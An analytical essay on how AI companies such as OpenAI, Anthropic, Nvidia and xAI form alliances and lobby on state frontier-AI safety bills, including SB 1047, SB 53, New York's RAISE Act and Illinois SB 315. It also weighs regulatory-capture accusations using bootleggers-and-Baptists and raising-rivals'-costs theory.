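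Each firm's choice changes the value of both alliances for all the others, so the model identifies stable splits, in which no firm would gain by switching sides on its own. Nine firms can divide into two alliances in 256 ways, including the case where they all join the same one. Axelrod and his co-authors found only two stable splits, and one of them differed from the actual outcome by a single firm. In 1988, AT&T and Sun led one side, while IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and Apollo were among the founders of the other, the Open Software Foundation.

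That is an impressive result for such a simple formula, but it produced two stable splits, so there were two chances for one to come close. The model also could not have predicted which of the two would happen.

The model fits the AI camps of 2026 less well. In September 정 put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one side, in favour of common standards and outside evaluation, and Meta and Nvidia on the other. The pairing of Meta and Nvidia fits easily, because Meta is one of Nvidia's main chip customers and barely competes with it. Musk's position also fits. He agreed about pace but was wary of a joint oversight body, and an alliance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would consist entirely of xAI's close rivals.

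But OpenAI and Anthropic compete about as closely as two companies can, and the model would put them on opposite sides. That prediction would have fit better in July, when OpenAI signed Jensen Huang's letter on open models and Anthropic was asking for mandatory testing.

The September failure probably comes from a difference between technical standards and laws. A computer maker that disliked AT&T's Unix could sell the competing version. A lab that stays out of its rival's coalition still has to obey any law the coalition wins, so it may do better to join and help write the text. In the formula, β shrinks and size matters more. This explanation was devised after the result was known, but later events can test it. If it is right, close rivals should cooperate more readily over binding law than over voluntary industry standards, which they can refuse to adopt.

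### Huang, Amodei and chip exports to China

Huang and Amodei have had one of the industry's longest quarrels, over chip exports, although they are not competitors. Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic needs them, so the two would be natural allies under Axelrod's model.

Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that export controls on chips were the main thing keeping China from having a fleet of AI systems equal to America's. That spring Anthropic urged the government to tighten the controls and said smugglers had hidden chips in false baby bumps and shipments of live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In June 2025 Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and suggested that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that suggestion an outrageous lie in an interview the next month.

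In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but Amodei continued to oppose selling advanced chips to China. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Pigman reported that he also went to Capitol Hill to support a ban on the sales with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. The Trump administration favoured the sales.

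Balance theory has trouble explaining the relationship between these two men, even without a third person involved. Under Heider's definition, which Cartwright and Harary quote, a pair is balanced only if the relationship is positive in all respects or negative in all respects. Theirs has been positive in business and negative in policy since at least November 2025, and neither side has shown signs of finding this unbearable. Colossus 1 runs on Nvidia chips, so the SpaceX lease increased Anthropic's use of hardware from the company whose sales Anthropic wanted to restrict.

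Companies can keep such relations going because different people run them. A purchasing team buys chips while a policy team lobbies against selling them in China. Anthropic also gives up less by taking this position than it may seem to, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to American buyers, including Anthropic. So although a large investor could not silence Anthropic on exports, Anthropic was not necessarily arguing against its own interest.

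### The break between Trump and Musk

Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then worked for him in the White House. On January 21, 2025, Trump stood beside Altman to announce Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion worth of AI data centres. Musk immediately posted that the backers did not have the money. Trump was now on good terms with both men, though they were enemies.

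Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025, though not because of Altman. Musk had left his government post and was attacking the president's tax and spending bill as a "disgusting abomination". On June 5 the two men traded insults for hours on their own social networks. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat that evening. A week later he wrote that some of his posts had gone too far, but in July he announced a new political party.

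The bill also included the ten-year ban on state AI regulation until the Senate removed it. Musk's public complaint was about the debt the bill would add, so the break should not count as an AI leader opposing the ban.

After the break, Trump and Altman were friends with a common opponent, Musk. This balanced triangle lasted only a few months, although such triangles should be stable. Musk and Trump shook hands at a memorial service in September 2025, and in November Musk was a guest at a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. Altman remained on good terms with Trump and on bad terms with Musk, so the triangle was strained just as it had been in January.

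Mutual dependence better explains why Trump and Musk reconciled. NASA had no other American spacecraft in regular service that could carry crews to the space station, and SpaceX relied heavily on government contracts. On June 5, the two men threatened to end these arrangements, which would have seriously harmed them both. Neither had a comparable reason to drop or embrace Altman. As a result, Musk and Altman, who were opponents in court, could both hope that the same president would listen to their companies on AI policy.

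### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that the company could not agree in good conscience. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk. That label would keep military contractors from using its models in defence work.

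Altman responded by telling his staff that OpenAI had the same limits as Anthropic and urging the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. But on the evening of February 27 he announced a deal to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. He said the contract respected both limits. Critics replied that its wording allowed the Pentagon to do whatever existing law permitted. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger language on domestic surveillance.

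Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own employers to hold to the same two limits. After Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but the dispute was still in the courts in May.

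At the level of companies, balance theory correctly predicts that the Pentagon and OpenAI, which both had a quarrel with Anthropic, would move closer together. Ordinary commerce would also explain this, since a rival's lost contract is an opportunity whether or not anybody dislikes the rival, so the case does not distinguish between the two explanations. Treating OpenAI as one actor with a single positive or negative tie also hides the fact that the company and part of its workforce took opposite sides of the dispute. Staff whom competitors want to hire have some power over their employers, and the letter may have made it harder for Altman to leave the first version of the contract unchanged.

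xAI complicates the picture further. Its models were becoming part of American defence programmes while Anthropic was shut out, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic încheie un acord cu SpaceX*. Until May, then, Musk was on good terms with the Pentagon and both were hostile to Anthropic, which is a balanced triangle. When he leased Anthropic his data centre, he relieved the strain in his triangle with Altman and Amodei and created a new one in his triangle with Amodei and the Pentagon.

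Vaccario and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty. In a large network, each tie belongs to several triangles, so a change that balances one may unbalance another. The enemy Musk shared with Amodei could explain the May deal, but Musk also shared a friend with Amodei's opponents. The simplest explanation for why that friend mattered less is the size of the rent.

### Who decides what counts as a plus

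All of these results depend on which ties are counted as positive or negative, and that choice leaves a lot of room for judgment. In an early experiment, the psychologist Jordan asked people to imagine 64 situations involving three parties and rate how unpleasant each felt. Balanced situations averaged 46 and unbalanced ones 57. Cartwright and Harary pointed out that Jordan had counted "no relationship" as a negative tie. When they set those cases aside, the averages became 39 and 66. This correction was reasonable, but it widened the gap from 11 points to 27 and so made the theory look much better.

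The harder problem with AI leaders is that the sign of a tie depends on the subject. In September 2026, Musk, Altman and Amodei all agreed on the pace of development, so every tie was positive and the triangle was balanced. Altman and Amodei also took the same side on an oversight body run with the large labs, while Musk opposed them, which is balanced too. The triangle is strained only if the lawsuit determines the sign between Musk and Altman. Vaccario and colleagues note that when people have several kinds of tie, whether their relationships count as balanced depends on how the researcher combines those ties.

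Even a plain statement of support can be hard to score. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early investor in OpenAI, said he "80% suspect[ed]" that Musk had made an earlier call for a slowdown to gain time to catch up, International Business Times reports. If he was right, Musk's support for a slowdown was a competitive move and arguably should be scored as negative. Khosla's suspicion also needs discounting because he has a financial interest in OpenAI.

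Axelrod's model has a similar weakness in its category of close rivals. An analyst who knows that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in September can classify them as distant rivals on matters of law, and the formula will then give the right answer. To prevent this, the analyst would have to set the signs, the sizes and the list of close rivals for each issue before a vote or joint letter, then compare the prediction with the result. For a bill on testing, the relevant tie is the one between the companies on testing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a positive tie on that issue, although they had spent the spring fighting over customers, the Pentagon and each other's honesty.

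## How state AI bills gained and lost company support

AI companies trade their support for changes to bills. State legislatures have a good record of these trades because companies put their terms in signed letters. First, a legislator and a few advocacy groups draft a bill. A company that files as "oppose unless amended" then offers to drop its opposition in return for certain changes, while one that files as "support if amended" offers to back the bill if it is changed. The legislator decides which offers to accept, and the governor signs or vetoes whatever the legislature passes.

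Between 2024 and 2026, legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed four frontier safety bills. California's governor vetoed the first, and the other three became law.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A release from his office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. In *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) counted ten major revisions before the bill passed.

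The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision.

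Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. It also had to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, outside auditors would check compliance every year. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Cloud companies had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

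If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

### Opponents that amendments could not win over

Google said it would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it, Meta expressed "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright, according to a committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google also warned the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the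 country's lead in technology.

Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator presented the bill as a scheme by market leaders to keep out small competitors. But Transformer pointed out that no big technology company had publicly supported it.

Meta had a more specific reason to object, because it published the weights of its Llama models. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over copies that other people modified, unless the changes used more than a set amount of computing. Meta could not monitor people or cut off their access once they had downloaded the models. Its state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times that Meta shared Wiener's goals but worried about open-source innovation, and that the bill was "really hard" to fix (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). The California Chamber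 of Commerce (2024) told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that no amendment could fix it.

Some of Wiener's fellow Democrats also opposed the bill. On August 15, eight who represented California in the US House asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Four days later, after a round of amendments, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote that they still opposed it. They argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support such a restrictive law. They also thought the bill would discourage open models, and that rules binding only a few large firms would give those firms influence over the regulator. But they liked the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting.

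### What Anthropic asked for and got

In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic might or might not support the bill.

Anthropic's main objection was that the state could punish a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It thought nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and it had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It proposed that each developer publish a plan of its own design, and that the state penalise only missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the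 liability.

Anthropic defended that last point by comparing AI models with laptops. Courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned with it, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the misuse. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought it had a duty to try.

The committee amended the bill on August 15. The final text met some of Anthropic's requests and not others:

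| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a Board of Frontier Models and an existing state agency took over some of its powers |
| Penalise companies before any harm only for missing plans, false statements or imminent risks | Main fines only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
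| Let the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges a developer's care | Included |
| Drop the penalty for perjury | Dropped |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Dropped |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Kept |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Still broad, and still covering contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |

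The amendments also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The earlier text required testing that came close to guaranteeing a model would not cause a catastrophe. The final version used a familiar standard under which courts ask whether a company behaved sensibly.

Several of Anthropic's requests would have made the bill less intrusive for the rest of the industry and also reduced Anthropic's own exposure to lawsuits, leaks and deadlines. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

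On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Wiener had given up a new state agency and much of the attorney general's power, and in return Anthropic gave the bill qualified support but did not endorse it. The company had warned him that it might not endorse the bill if he accepted only some of the changes it had asked for.

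### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day under the heading "OPPOSE". It argued that the federal government should handle risks from weapons as a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI did not argue that the safety duties themselves were wrong. It did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks, an objection that no amendment to a state bill could have met.

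Altman had told the Senate the year before that he favoured regulating powerful models, and the letter is consistent with that position only if federal regulation was a realistic alternative. The bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported dealt with a federal safety institute, research resources and education, and none would have put comparable duties on developers.

Elon Musk posted that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 Hollywood actors, directors and other figures urged Newsom in a letter to sign it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported it. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day, 29 to 9.

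Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky. He wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about where AI was heading.

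Wiener's office answered that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The law that Newsom signed a year later also covered only large models and ignored where people used them, so his objections on those two points cannot have been decisive, at least on their own. Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that the burden on them mattered too. But nothing in the message shows that any particular company changed his mind.

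### SB 53: disclosure with fewer obligations

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state write better rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, which his office described as turning the labs' voluntary safety commitments into law.

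SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Wiener left out SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown capability, customer checks and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train.

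Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said it still preferred a federal law, but that AI would advance before Washington acted. Newsom signed the bill that month. OpenAI had meanwhile sent subpoenas to some of the bill's supporters.

Most of SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 counteroffer, including the 15 days for reporting incidents. But SB 53 leaves out the counteroffer's provision making developers share liability for a catastrophe that a poor safety plan had helped to cause. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had called incentives of this kind essential, because with transparency alone, companies might publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53 a year later. It may have concluded that getting part of its proposal was better than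 another veto, and the lighter law also suited its business.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, by votes of 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and an industry-funded super PAC later tried to keep Bores out of Congress. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* puts the fines in that version at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have produced the same amounts for a model at its $100 million threshold.

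Governor Kathy Hochul could seek changes to the bill without vetoing it, because New York allows "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature agrees to pass a second one that changes it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's. City & State (2025) called her proposal a complete rewrite and described a stalemate, which ended when legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut.

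Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she said that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That objection does not explain why the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, since the original, higher figures were just as specific. The bill kept one difference from California's law, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

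IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the signed law. Gounardes said that it had passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology firms. Hochul also had to consider the federal government. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that President Trump had issued his order against state AI laws eight days before the signing. A law close to California's would at least not add to the patchwork of state laws he objected to.

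### Illinois and the return of audits

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have covered only developers that had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that this approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

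Anthropic opposed the OpenAI-backed bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). It backed SB 3261, which required plans for public safety and child protection, set up incident reporting and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Legal experts told Munis that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law usually holds companies responsible for harm from highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent or recklessness would be hard to prove when AI was involved.

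By May the two companies supported the same bill, SB 315, which State Senator Mary Edly-Allen modelled on the California and New York laws. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. A trade group representing other AI companies opposed it, and Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to NBC News' questions, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

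SB 315 was the first of these laws to require independent audits. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that AI safety experts told WIRED it would be the country's leading check on the big AI companies, whereas the law firm Akerman called it "intentionally modest". Both descriptions are fair. The auditors check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, so companies set most of the standard themselves. Under SB 1047, auditors would also have checked whether a company was taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, a standard Anthropic had criticized in August 2024 as too ambiguous.

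OpenAI had changed its view of state laws since 2024. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it now called the three similar laws "reverse federalism", meaning that the states could together create a national standard. This was consistent with its earlier complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because the three laws were nearly identical. The Illinois law also added little to OpenAI's obligations. The company already had to meet similar requirements in California and would soon have to in New York, so the main new requirement was the audit.

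| Bill | Main duties | Maximum fines | Company positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, incident reports in 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments; OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed; Google opposed unless amended; Meta critical | Vetoed September 2024 |
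| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports usually in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI later cited its work with legislators | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety framework, incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed version | Takes effect January 2027 |
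| SB 315, Illinois | Published safety framework, incident reports, annual audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic supported; a trade group opposed | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Company support or weaker duties

The later bills may have become law because leading companies broke with the rest of the industry, or because the bills required less. The votes show that legislatures did not need the companies' consent. California's legislature passed SB 1047 over the objections of OpenAI and much of the industry, and New York's passed the stricter version of the RAISE Act with almost no opposition in the Senate. If company support affected whether these bills became law, it did so mainly by influencing the governors.

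New York provides the best evidence that weaker duties mattered. The sponsors, the governor and the year stayed the same while the text changed, and Hochul signed only after securing the changes. The companies may have persuaded her to demand them, as Gounardes's complaint about lobbying suggests. In that case, the industry won the changes by opposing the strict version and gave up little by later supporting the weak one.

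The California bills cannot settle the question, because Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly than SB 1047, and SB 53 also imposed lighter duties. These differences were connected, since Anthropic had stated its conditions for support in writing and SB 53 came much closer to meeting them.

Illinois offers the best evidence that the split in the industry affected legislation. New York's bill had included an audit requirement but lost it during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 survived a fierce lobbying campaign that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. Their support for the bill would have made it harder for other companies to argue that audits were unworkable. But SB 315 might well have passed without them, since it drew no votes against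 it in the House and only five in the Senate.

A company's backing was not enough by itself, since OpenAI's support did not make the liability shield popular. Weaker duties better explain why governors signed these bills, while the split in the industry may explain why Illinois kept its audits. A bill as demanding as SB 1047 that both companies supported, or a simple disclosure bill that both opposed, would be a much better test of how much company support matters.

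## Whether safety rules favour the companies that ask for them

Anthropic and OpenAI may have backed the Illinois audits because they worry about dangerous AI. Their critics suspect regulatory capture. Since compliance costs a small company more relative to its size, a leading lab could ask for safety rules to hold back smaller competitors.

Economists set out both halves of this argument in 1983. One theory explains how such rules win political support, and the other explains how a company can profit from a rule it must also obey.

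### Bootleggers and Baptists

The theory of political support comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses.

His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. The two groups don't have to like each other or even meet. The Baptists supply a public reason for the laws, which the bootleggers could hardly do themselves.

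The Baptists can be right about alcohol even if the theory is true. But the theory is a reason to read the text of a law closely, because the two groups want different things from it. A Baptist wants people to drink less, while a bootlegger wants them to drink as much as before and buy it from him.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *AI Will Save the World*, using Prohibition as his example. As Fortune (2023) explained, his Baptists sincerely blamed alcohol for America's moral decline, and his bootleggers stood to get rich if it became illegal. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes his warning that big AI companies could use "incorrect claims of AI risk" to obtain a government-protected cartel. His warning relies heavily on the word "incorrect", which Yandle's theory cannot justify. If the risk is real, a rule that enriches the leading labs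 might still be worth having.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company may do better to raise its competitors' costs than to try to ruin them by cutting prices. A company loses money while it is cutting prices, but it can profit immediately from raising competitors' costs, even if none of them close. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

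Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. They produce less, so the market price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, then in simplified notation:

**price rise = m / (1 + e / (f × (1 − s)))**

Here m is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost and s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by e% and small firms expand their output by f%. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

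For example, if s is 0.5, e is 1 and f is 2, a rule that adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $1. The dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than $1 to its own cost per unit.

Much of the expense of complying with AI safety rules is fixed, because a lab needs roughly the same safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it helps a dominant firm mainly by driving competitors out or discouraging new ones.

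Suppose a rule costs every developer $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, and 30% for one with $100 million. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the rule reduces the large company's profit from $6 billion to $5.97 billion and turns the small company's $20 million profit into a $10 million loss.

The small company may well close, but the large one still loses money on the rule. At the same profit margin, it needs $150 million in new sales to recover its $30 million, and the small company had only $100 million in sales to lose. The strategy pays only if the rule removes several such competitors, or one that would have grown much larger.

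### What SB 53's thresholds change

That calculation assumes that everyone has to comply, but California's SB 53 applies its duties only above certain thresholds. The law's text, recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer", which has many more duties, is one that together with its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The table uses the hypothetical $30 million as the cost of the full set of duties.

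| Annual revenue | Model above 10^26 operations? | Duties under SB 53 | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | No | None as a frontier developer | 0% |
| $100 million | Yes | A basic report on each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Well below 30% |
| $600 million | Yes | All of these, plus a published safety framework and risk assessments | 5% |
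| $30 billion | Yes | The same as at $600 million | 0.1% |

The thresholds remove most of the burden from startups and leave the heaviest relative burden on companies that have just passed $500 million. Those companies are more likely than startups to threaten a leading lab. Counting affiliates also prevents a lab owned by a large company from claiming to be small.

The thresholds partly address David Sacks's objection about the makers of small custom models. Under the law's wording, a startup that adapts someone else's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses that much computation itself. But it could suffer indirectly if a rule made its supplier stop publishing open weights. SB 53 requires only disclosure, so this effect should be small. A federal power to block releases, which Dario Amodei wants, could have a larger effect.

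SB 53 probably costs the leading labs far less than $30 million. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported enough. For a lab that already reported enough, the law resembles Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless standard. The companies it would put at a disadvantage are other large developers that had been doing less.

### The accusations against Anthropic and other labs

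Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

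The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that his case centred on Anthropic's positions on legislation and that Clark found the attack "perplexing". Those positions are public and show that Anthropic wanted influence. But "principally responsible" does not fit the history of the bills. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic refused to support it until legislators weakened it.

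The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. The claim remains hearsay from unnamed people, and Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it directly.

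Sacks also compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay. This argument does not depend on what Amodei said in private. Even if the regulator charged nothing, a queue would hurt a company with one product and little cash more than one with several products and plenty of cash.

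That September, Vice President JD Vance extended the suspicion to the whole group of labs. According to the Hindustan Times article, he told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging for regulation, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. His remark included no evidence about any particular company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave a more concrete reason for concern. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while most startups and open-source developers do not.

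Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg focused on who would end up with power. In a letter on open weights dated July 24, 2026, Huang asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. Zuckerberg followed with a newspaper article on July 28 and a 6,500-word manifesto on August 10. In an interview about the manifesto, he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discussed. He also wrote that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead.

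Safety rules could concentrate power even if every lab that wanted them were sincere. But this is a prediction, and whether it comes true depends on the law. A licence requirement restricts who can release a model, whereas mandatory disclosure leaves everyone free to do so.

The accusers have interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, which sells such access, was on a longer list that Microsoft published, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). On the same day as his manifesto, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would publish the weights of new models. Sacks's venture firm owns stakes in AI startups. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that name for alleging regulatory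 capture in order to defeat regulation. Such interests are a reason to check both the accusations and the labs' requests for rules.

### How Anthropic answers

A week after Sacks's first attack, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a good answer for startups that are customers, but it is less convincing for the few that train competing models, because they could fail without Anthropic losing a customer.

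According to Kahn, Amodei wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He thought AI tended to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. In his view, open weights help only partly, since users still need computers to run the models.

Salop and Scheffman noted that companies may lobby for costly regulations that fall on themselves as well as their rivals, and an equal cost can even raise profits across an industry that new firms find hard to enter. A company can therefore ask for a rule that binds itself without believing in the rule, although supporters of regulation also argue that it would not. The important question is whether the rule costs the company more or less than it costs its competitors.

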